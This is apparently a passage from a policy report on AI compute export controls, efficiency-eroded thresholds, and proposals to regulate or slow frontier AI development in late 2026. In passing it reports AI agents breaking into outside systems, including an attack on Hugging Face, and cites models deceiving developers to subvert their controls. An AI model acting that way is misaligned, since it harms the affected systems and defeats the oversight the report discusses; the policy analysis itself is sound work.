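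| Step | Main companies | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest chip patterns | ASML (Netherlands) | The only supplier |
| Chip design | Nvidia, then AMD, Google and Amazon | Nvidia has 80% or more of sales |
| Foundry | TSMC (Taiwan), then Samsung | TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips |
| Cloud data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | The three have about 60% of worldwide cloud spending |
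| Frontier developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others | About three firms at the very front |

The percentages are common industry estimates from 2024 and 2025 and may be somewhat out of date. They also overstate Nvidia's share of computing power, because sales figures leave out the many in-house chips that Google and Amazon use in their own data centres.

The supply chain is narrowest at the foundry and the machine maker, neither of which is American. The United States reaches them through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to some goods that foreign factories make with American technology. Controls there affect nearly everyone, but a foundry cannot tell whether a chip will recommend videos or train a frontier model. Data-centre operators are better placed to know who their customers are, but there are many more of them than foundries.

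Even so, only a few operators may matter for a particular purpose. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, used Epoch AI's data to examine overseas data centres linked to Chinese tenants. About 94% of the tracked capacity was at three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The United States has required licences to ship Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of its generation, to China since 2022. Chinese developers responded by renting chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026 BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, released an interim final rule, effective 19 November, which it said was meant to stop companies from getting round the existing controls through data centres in third countries (BIS 2026). According to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*,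 Commerce skipped prior notice and comment by using its exemption under the 2018 export control act.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries, mostly ones under US arms embargoes. A subsidiary elsewhere counts if its ultimate parent is based in one of these countries.

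TPP stands for total processing performance. It is roughly the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,800. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in a group, and

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760$$

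which agrees with the published equivalents of about 750 or 760 H100s. Because the unit measures performance, faster chips use up the allowance sooner. About 300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips reach it.

The new threshold amounts to a small cluster. Under an earlier rule, BIS had planned to let exporters ship more than twice as much to each customer per year without a licence, up to 26,900,000 TPP, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Oracle had reportedly agreed to lease 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent, well over a hundred times the new threshold, but cancelled in early November when US officials raised concerns.

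BIS also anticipated some obvious ways around the threshold. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator cannot stay below it by splitting a customer's work between data centres that share computing resources. Renting through an intermediary does not avoid it either. Chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if the operator starts using them for a restricted customer. BIS expects the exporter to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, and WilmerHale notes that if the centre cannot or will not give enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a violation. Nvidia therefore has a reason to police operators, who in turn have a reason to police their customers.

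BIS gave operators already serving restricted customers 90 days to get a licence. Its guidance of 1 December put the deadline at 17 February 2027, VOA reported. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, but exempts American buyers if the exporter reports the shipments monthly.

### What happened to Chinese developers

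Suppliers and lenders reacted before any deadline arrived. The Financial Times reported on 26 November, ten days after the rule's release, that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four South-East Asian countries. It also reported that TSMC and Samsung had begun to pause chip shipments to some Chinese companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance, because the same rule tightened the checks on foundries. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* reports that bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for a Malaysian data centre that would have served ByteDance.

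The evidence on release dates is weaker because much of it comes from unnamed sources. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, covers two Chinese developers, Z.AI and Moonshot, neither of which had responded to Reuters by publication.

| Company | Reported effect | Who said so |
|---|---|---|
| Z.AI | GLM-5.5, due in November, has slipped and may now come in the first quarter of 2027 or later | Unnamed sources |
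| Moonshot | Interval between major releases could grow from 6 months to 12 or more if it loses all overseas compute | One unnamed source |
| Moonshot | Kimi K4 could come around the middle of 2027 | The same unnamed source |
| Tencent | A future version of its Hunyuan model may take longer to develop | President Martin Lau, on an earnings call |
| Alibaba | May scale back its long-term data-centre expansion | Chief executive Eddie Wu |

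The rule cannot explain all of this. GLM-5.5 was already running late, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation mostly slows post-training, the refinement that produces updates to an existing model, while losing compute mostly slows pretraining, the much larger run that gives a new flagship its basic abilities. If he is right, most of the rule's effect should appear in 2027, and the missed November date is poor evidence of it.

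ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about a fifth of all their AI compute, and about a third of the compute in clusters suitable for frontier training, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. Other estimates of the rented share are around 30%. For every 10% of the rented compute that the rule stops, ChinaTalk expects China's frontier compute to fall a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028. At that rate, stopping half of the rented compute would put it a little over five months further behind.

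That would be a delay in compute, and ChinaTalk warns that the delay in capability would probably be shorter because Chinese developers can still distil or steal from American models. The estimate also depends heavily on enforcement, which accounts for about half the spread in its results. If the estimate is right and the rule stops half of the rented compute, the delay would be nearly a third of the 17 months that Congress typically took to pass a statute after a disaster. That time would be useful, but the rule doesn't require anyone to use it for safety legislation.

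### How long the gap stayed open

Chip suppliers changed course within days of the rule, but the rule took years. As with the EU AI Act, the times below are not strictly regulatory lags.

| Date | Step | Time before the rule took effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | BIS restricts chip exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China, without mentioning rental | 3 years 1 month |
| January 2025 | Biden administration publishes the AI Diffusion Rule | 1 year 10 months |
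| May 2025 | Trump administration says it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule | 1 year 6 months |
| January 2026 | House passes the Remote Access Security Act | 10 months |
| Late August 2026 | Press reports that Commerce is drafting a rule | Under 3 months |
| 19 November 2026 | The new rule takes effect | 0 |

The Diffusion Rule, formally BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, was also an interim final rule. It would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips, with rules that varied by country group, and taken limited steps against remote access. Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS announced in May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, that it would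 not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement took 18 months. Slow procedure was not the problem, because BIS had published a binding rule on time and then declined to enforce it.

The House passed a bill on remote access in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but it has not become law (Introl, *Remote Access Security Act*). That same month, BIS loosened its policy on chip sales, replacing its presumption against licences for certain chips going to China with case-by-case review (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes this combination as sending mixed signals about what the United States wanted. In May the rentals were still legal, even in data centres inside the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Some Chinese customers had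 reserved capacity in South-East Asia for five to seven years.

The delay gave data center operators time to expand. In the ten months after the House vote, from January to October 2026, capacity at the Johor sites and one on the Indonesian island of Batam grew by the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s, by ChinaTalk's count. The tenants of these sites are probably Chinese, and the added capacity is more than half the size of the rented pool that the rule is now meant to shut off.

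A scandal seems to have helped get the rule out in the end. The rule was released days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive while the government was scrutinising Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer suspected of passing chips to China. The board reinstated him a week later. Commerce had been working on a draft since at least August, according to Gear Live's *The US Is Reportedly Drafting a Rule to Stop China Renting* (2026). Because a draft already existed, the scandal worked much like one of Kingdon's policy windows. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Agencies rarely say this about their own regulations, and it suggests that the administration had been divided.

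BIS now maintains that some rentals were already illegal under the October 2023 restriction, which it reads as covering chips in third countries if a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It has invited violators to report themselves. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats this claim with open disbelief. If BIS is right, enforcement failed for three years; otherwise, the law had a gap. In either case the chips were in use, and concentration in the supply chain did not make officials decide sooner.

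### Smuggling and weak enforcement

Critics doubt that BIS can enforce the rule. Chips have reached Chinese companies in large numbers despite export controls. Megaspeed has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and Commerce and the Justice Department have confirmed a criminal investigation. Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that Chinese companies have built several large clusters in China from smuggled hardware, including Blackwell chips.

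The rule also has gaps. It does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could apparently rent computing power in Virginia, although ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. It also exempts data centres that provide computing power only for "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks products or videos, provided the exporter reports this. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance. ByteDance has an enormous recommender system and also trains frontier models, and an inspector outside a building cannot easily tell which of the two the chips are used for.

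BIS expects about a hundred more licence applications a year and will decide them case by case, but it has not said what would count for or against approval. The Fable 5 order had the same weakness. A generous licensing policy could undo most of the rule without a repeal.

The reply is that a control can slow a frontier developer even if some chips are smuggled past it. Smugglers can move servers in small batches, but a competitive training run needs many thousands of connected chips and enough power to run them. Industry insiders quoted in the Hindustan Times article say the smuggled clusters fall far short of demand. Large sites are also hard to hide. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Inspectors could then compare the two figures.

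The reply is more convincing for flagship training than for smaller uses, because a group that needs a few hundred chips can legally stay under the threshold. The reply also assumes that Commerce wants to enforce the rule, and the department's handling of the Diffusion Rule gives some reason to doubt that.

Another difficulty is that effective enforcement gives China a stronger reason to replace American chips. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has been training its next flagship, V5, on Huawei chips, according to unnamed sources. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. He said that China's industry still struggles to supply enough capacity for training. If it overcomes that shortage, Washington's influence over Chinese developers will shrink, however concentrated the supply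 of Nvidia chips remains. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues listed this kind of decoupling among the risks.

### Models that already exist

Taking away a developer's compute delays its next training run but does not remove the models it has already trained. Within a week, while GLM-5.5 was late, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it had built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.AI says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models about three or four times as large, but this claim needs independent testing.

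Running a model takes compute too, so the rule has some effect here. A company that serves millions of customers needs far more than 760 H100s, and ChinaTalk points out that the threshold is low enough to cover large deployments as well as training. But an attacker needs only a few servers to run one copy of a model that searches for software flaws. Compute controls therefore limit how widely a developer can offer an existing model more than they limit what a single user can do with it.

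This makes compute controls a poor emergency tool. Commerce's letter to Anthropic stopped public use of Fable 5 within hours, whereas the November rule will have its largest effect on models that would have appeared in 2027 or later. If officials discover a dangerous ability after a release, the developer has already used the compute that produced it.

The November rule is also aimed at Chinese companies. The agents that broke into outside systems during tests in the summer of 2026 belonged to American developers, and the rule does not limit how much compute those developers can use at home. The government could reach them through the same few chip suppliers and cloud operators, and Sastry and colleagues proposed reporting duties and joint control of risky training runs for this purpose. But it would need legal authority over domestic training, which export law is poorly suited to provide.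 The rule is good evidence that a few companies can carry out a compute control quickly, but not that Washington would impose one on its own industry.

### Efficiency gains and fixed thresholds

A threshold written in units of computing power becomes weaker as developers learn to do more with less. If the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* months it has fallen by

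$$E = g^{\,t/12}$$

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance in language models was halving about every eight months, which makes *g* close to 3. The uncertainty was wide, and the fast end of the range, a halving every five months, makes *g* a little over 5. Over 17 months, *E* is about 4.7 (3 to the power 1.42) in a central case with *g* at 3, and about 13 (6 to the power 1.42) in a fast case with *g* at 6.

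| Time after the threshold is set | Fall in compute needed, at 3× a year | What 760 H100s can then match | Fall in compute needed, at 6× a year | What 760 H100s can then match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 2.5-fold | 1,900 H100s | 4.5-fold | 3,400 H100s |
| 17 months | 4.7-fold | 3,600 H100s | 13-fold | 9,600 H100s |
| 22 months | 7.5-fold | 5,700 H100s | 27-fold | 20,000 H100s |

The "match" columns give the number of H100s that would have been needed for the same result when the threshold was set. This erosion comes from better algorithms and training methods, which export officials cannot measure. Better chips do not cause it, because TPP already counts their extra performance.

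DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which roughly matched GPT-5 after an estimated 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> training operations, shows what the erosion could mean. A developer that rented 760 H100s, just under the threshold, and ran them at a third of their peak speed would perform about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in three months. Training the same model would then take about 15 months. After 17 months of efficiency gains, it would take about three months if the gains were 3× a year and about five weeks if they were 6×. This rough calculation assumes that the developer gets the full gains and that so small a cluster can handle so large a model.

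How much this matters depends on the purpose of the control. If Washington wants to keep Chinese developers behind American ones, erosion is a modest problem, because American developers get more efficient too and have far more chips. By April 2028, 17 months after the rule, a GPT-5-class model would be far behind the frontier if Epoch's trend held. But if the aim is to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach, such as the hacking skill that led Anthropic to restrict Claude Mythos, distance from the frontier doesn't matter, because the ability remains just as dangerous and takes less compute to reproduce each year.

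The abandoned Diffusion Rule had a similar weakness. Besides chips, it controlled the weights of closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. GPT-5 topped Epoch's index when it came out in August 2025, yet Epoch's admittedly speculative estimate is that it was trained with fewer than 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If that is right, the threshold would have missed the top-ranked model seven months after the rule was published.

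BIS could lower the threshold as efficiency improves, and Sastry and colleagues recommended that governments revisit such controls periodically. To offset 17 months of gains, BIS would have to lower it from 12,000,000 TPP to about 2,500,000 (160 H100s) in the central case and about 950,000 (60 H100s) in the fast case. It could write a falling threshold into the regulation to avoid a new rulemaking each time. But a limit of 60 chips would cover ordinary businesses and university laboratories, and Sastry and colleagues also advised leaving small-scale compute alone to protect privacy and avoid needless burdens. They acknowledged that some specialised models, for example in military use, might be dangerous while needing little compute. Officials cannot identify those by counting chips at any threshold they could reasonably enforce.

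## The reply that powers can be prepared in advance or development slowed

Commerce stopped Fable 5, and later restricted the rental of chips, under laws that Congress had written for exports. Those laws suited neither purpose well, and lawyers still disagree about what the Fable 5 order controlled. One way to do better is to give government suitable powers before a disaster, so that Congress has less to do afterwards. Another is to slow AI development, so that less changes while government works.

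At the current pace, a 17-month lag allows the time horizon to grow roughly 19-fold. Both proposals would reduce that growth. Halving the lag through preparation would cut it to about 4.4-fold, as would slowing development so that the doubling time rises from four months to eight. Doing both would cut it to about twofold.

### Building capacity before writing rules

The most modest version of this reply comes from *Radical Optionality*, by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, who is senior policy director at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank. They argue that a government that acts early may lock in bad rules, while one that acts late may no longer be able to do much. They reject leaving the matter to the market because competition pushes companies to underinvest in safety. They also reject strict precaution because it offers little guidance on what to regulate when nobody knows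 what the danger will be.

Their alternative is to prepare to regulate without yet doing so. Governments would:

- require developers to report on their models, and train officials to make sense of the reports;
- protect employees who disclose dangers to the authorities;
- share information about models with close allies;
- write definitions that an agency can update, instead of fixing them in a statute;
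- learn to test models before release;
- publish voluntary standards for keeping model weights safe from thieves.

Winter and Bullock expect this to cost taxpayers money but burden companies very little. Their argument depends mostly on the assumption that institutions take a long time to build. The history of rulemaking supports that assumption, since OSHA spent more than half of its time on each standard before proposing it. The Fable 5 episode also supports it, since officials who had already published a test for dangerous jailbreaks might have settled the matter in a few days instead of 18.

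They are less convincing about the burden. Their list leaves room for mandatory government testing, which can delay a product. The "appropriately flexible authorities" they want would presumably include some power to stop a model, and companies and investors would have to plan around that power even if nobody used it. Having a power also does not ensure that officials use it in time. The FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX after the first crash but did not do so until after the second.

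Anthropic proposed stronger measures in the policy framework it published alongside Amodei's essay in June 2026. Developers would have to test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over an AI system, and automated AI research that makes the first three worse. They would publish the results, have at least one independent evaluator review them, and protect their model weights from theft by insiders and outsiders. The government could block or deter the deployment of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe, and impose fines that are tied to a company's global revenue and rise with each violation.

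The rules would cover only models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and only if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. Anthropic suggests that lawmakers might begin with a lighter version and strengthen it as the testing profession matures. It also wants safeguards against misuse of the blocking power. That is understandable, given that the company lost its best models over a three-day-old jailbreak report within days of publishing the proposal.

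### How fast the existing and proposed powers could work

Several governments already have parts of such a system, and two bills in Congress would add others.

| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | When a developer must report an incident | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Without undue delay | Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it |
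| FRONTIER Act | Pending in the US House | Required, to the Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary can suspend or restrict development or deployment |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Pending in the US House | Required | Homeland Security can order a shutdown or slowdown |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | None |

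The Commission's power comes from Article 93 of the AI Act. The Commission may ask for documents, evaluate the model itself, and hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before requesting a restriction. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but must first share its preliminary findings and hear the company's answer. The Act sets no deadlines for these steps. A cooperative developer could withdraw a model within days of a request. One that fought the request could probably keep selling the model for months, but would risk a very large fine. Because the Act was written for AI models, the Commission would not have to argue over whether answering a question is an export.

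In the United States, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the three-tier FRONTIER Act in July 2026. According to Policy Gradients, a policy newsletter, every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. Large developers would also need a third party to certify that they follow their chosen safety framework. A licensed "independent verification organization" would judge whether that framework is good enough, but only for the very largest developers.

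The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *FRONTIER Act*, puts the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A risk already concerns the future, so the word "impending" doesn't settle how near the harm must be. A Secretary acting quickly could adopt a broad reading that a judge later narrows.

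The essay *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the bill would let officials learn about incidents that it would not let them stop. Three of the bill's four triggers for a critical safety incident require no harm. A developer would have to report, for example, that an outsider had gained access to its model weights, or that a model had deceived the developer to subvert its controls. But the Secretary could use the emergency power only against something on the scale of a catastrophe. The Fable 5 jailbreak probably would not have met that threshold, at least on Anthropic's account. The bill would therefore have put Commerce in a weaker position than the export letter did, which may be a good thing if the letter was an overreaction.

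The bill's halting power could work quickly, since a Secretary can issue an emergency order without detailed rules. The verification system would take longer, because Commerce would first have to write regulations and license the verifiers. Penalties are another weakness. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) gives a maximum of $1 million per violation per day. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in a November share sale, enough to pay one such fine every day for more than 220 years. Fines tied to revenue, as in the EU Act and Anthropic's own framework, would deter a company of that size much better.

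Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the same week. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that companies would also have to build the technical means to shut down, throttle or suspend their systems. This requirement may save more time than the emergency power itself. Anthropic could turn Fable 5 off for everyone in an evening but could not turn it off for foreigners alone. A developer that had prepared finer controls would have had more choices that night.

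State laws shorten an earlier stage, the time before the government learns of an incident. In the invented Harrier case, the developer detected the misuse on 12 March and told the government 13 days later, on 25 March. California's 15-day limit would have made no difference. New York's 72-hour limit would have moved the report to 15 March. If the order had again followed three days later, it would have come 14 days after the attack instead of 24. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier developers. Reporting deadlines do not help when the developer has not noticed the harm.

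The federal bills could remove some of these state duties. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 notes that the FRONTIER Act would override state rules on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, while leaving consumer protection and the protection of minors to the states. An earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, could have displaced three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan justify this by saying that companies need one national standard. Whether the country gained or lost time would depend on how good the replacement was.

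For now there is no replacement. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Congress had enacted neither bill by early December, and both will lapse unless it does so before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe the party's plans for AI as unclear. They report that some incoming committee leaders oppose a special AI panel because it would take work from their own committees. Lau, Frame and colleagues also expect that states may move faster.

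### Amodei's proposals to slow development

On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities. It links to an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei had seen little value in earlier calls for a pause, such as the one in 2023, because he did not see what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 were too weak to deceive or scheme coherently, so studying them would have taught researchers little about more dangerous ones.

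He said he had changed his mind because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents with similar motives and greater ability could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Researchers can already learn a great deal from current models about how AI goes wrong. He thought "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

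Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreement with China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei asked for government support for the second, because competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law.

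On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation:

1. Developers assess the risks of a frontier model before they train it or use it internally, as well as before its release, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations that they license, test the models and can block dangerous ones.
3. Evaluators work inside every frontier company, as bank supervisors do inside some banks.
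4. Companies wait before they use a much more capable model to develop its successors.
5. An agency sets levels of capability and the safeguards that each requires, and blocks models that reach a level without them.

The fifth principle differs most from the FRONTIER Act. It would let an agency block the training or release of a model that was too capable for its safeguards, even if no catastrophe was imminent. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) explains that Amodei prefers this to a cap on the computing power that companies may use for new capabilities. Unlike such a cap, a capability threshold does not weaken as training becomes more efficient. But it needs tests that still work on the strongest models, and METR has been struggling to test those.

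The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports a suggested wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could later lengthen. As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, during which its staff can use a new model for safety and security work but not to make future models more capable.

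A rough calculation shows how far these waits might set researchers back. If the time horizon doubles every four months, or 122 days, a model that is *w* days behind the newest one has a fraction 2<sup>−w/122</sup> of its horizon. Researchers who wait 14 days have about 92% of the newest model's horizon, a difference they barely notice. Those who wait 60 days have 71%, and those who wait 90 days have 60%. Real models arrive in steps, so the true figures would change in jumps. How much the wait slows progress depends on how much of that progress comes from the newest model, which few people outside the companies know.

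Even if each generation were delayed by a full 90 days, it would take about four generations to gain one extra year, and with a 60-day delay it would take six. The real delay would be shorter than the wait, since researchers could keep working with the previous model. If Amodei wants a year or two, most of that time will have to come from the power to block models that lack safeguards, or from longer waits later.

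### What Anthropic has already delayed

Anthropic also moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly as long as the median lead at the top of Epoch AI's index, and about a third of the time horizon's doubling time. Smaller training experiments are continuing, so Anthropic will make up some of the time.

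The company is using the delay to move more than a hundred engineers from capabilities to safety and security, in addition to the dozens who have already moved. It is also setting up isolated computing clusters where model weights would be harder to steal. It has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News.

Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that this proves much. Outsiders did not see the original schedule and cannot check the new one, and Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough to resume. In the prospectus it filed in October, the company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month. It also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading, so the products that currently earn money arrived on time. The blogger accepts that the delay is probably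 real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

In September, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* complained that nobody had named a model that the calls to slow down would delay. Anthropic has since named one, more or less, and accepted a commercial cost. But a delay that a company can end whenever it likes is a poor substitute for a binding rule, as Amodei himself argues.

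### OpenAI's response

OpenAI replied a few hours after Amodei's second essay with *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how much more intelligent AI may become than people. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. They worry that even an AI that shares human values could slip out of control if nobody understood what it was doing. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders control.

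Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each level of capability. The first test would be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. To measure capability, OpenAI suggests perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p<sub>i</sub>* to the *i*-th word or word fragment that actually comes next, then over *N* of them its perplexity is

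$$P = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower scores are better. Measuring perplexity does not require a set of tasks that a strong model might exhaust, so it avoids the problem at the top of METR's chart. But scores depend on the text and on how a model splits it into fragments, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that they are hard to compare across companies. He has also acknowledged that perplexity does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. These techniques account for much of the progress since 2024, so a limit based on perplexity alone would be easy to get around.

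The larger difference from Amodei's plan is enforcement. OpenAI relies on agreement between companies, and does not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limits. It does describe the problem that a law would solve. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals were following similar standards.

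### Critics who want stronger limits

Some people who share Amodei's worries think his plan is too weak. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, called the proposed waits "too fast" and said nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, object to judging models one at a time, because nobody can reliably tell what a model will be able to do. They fear companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval." Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced development until Congress has passed comprehensive rules.

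The commentator thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the principles but doubts that reports and audits would constrain AI companies. He points out that Anthropic already wrote one safety document to satisfy California's law and keeps another, its own scaling policy, "for real". He also thinks the evaluators now working inside AI companies have had less access than an employee would.

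Bullock, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, called Amodei's November essay very good but accused Anthropic of lobbying for the opposite. The only federal bill the company had promoted was an October draft that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only when they posed imminent catastrophic harm. Anthropic has since promised to revise it. Its lobbying record is a good reason to judge the company by the next bill it supports, but it is not evidence against the essay's principles.

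### The case against early rules

Many opponents of these measures think that early rules would do more harm than late ones. The philosophical version of their case goes back to David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), which described the dilemma Amodei cites, that a technology is easiest to change before anyone can foresee its effects. Early rules can also become hard to change, because companies build their compliance departments around them and then resist revisions.

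Negotiators had to rewrite the EU's AI Act halfway through. Colorado passed an AI Act on discrimination by automated systems in May 2024, but postponed it until at least June 2026, more than two years after enactment, according to Curl and Rozenshtein's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026). They also count over 1,200 state bills on AI in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. House Speaker Mike Johnson argued in September that Congress must not rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*.

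Collingridge's own answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse. Radical optionality follows this advice, since a government can stop collecting reports far more easily than it can dismantle a licensing system. A halting power also commits a government to little if its orders expire unless officials renew them. The objection is stronger against detailed duties and fixed numbers. The FRONTIER Act, like California's law, uses a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, and any such figure will become outdated unless an agency can change it.

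Another objection is that regulation protects the companies that ask for it. President Trump dismissed the September calls to slow down, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever wanted rules that could bankrupt them, and called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". In 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes its industry's rules to suit itself. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion column, adds that many of the outside evaluators have financial or personal ties to Anthropic, so mandatory audits would put Amodei's associates in charge of his competitors.

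The column also criticizes the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in Anthropic's draft legislation. It puts today's frontier models at around 10<sup>27</sup>, a hundred times higher, and concludes that the rules would reach far beyond the frontier. Anthropic's June framework avoids most of this problem by also requiring large revenue or research spending, which start-ups lack. The threshold is low partly because one of 10<sup>26</sup> would probably have missed GPT-5.

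The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of regulatory capture. He argues that captured regulation usually develops over years and out of public view, while people are debating AI regulation openly and mostly distrust the industry. That is not an adequate answer to the worry about evaluators. If nearly everyone qualified to inspect a frontier company has worked with one, the law should set rules on funding and conflicts of interest. The FRONTIER Act makes a start, with an annual GAO report on whether the verifiers are independent. If Bullock is right about Anthropic's lobbying, the more likely form of capture is a weak federal law that stops states from passing strong ones.

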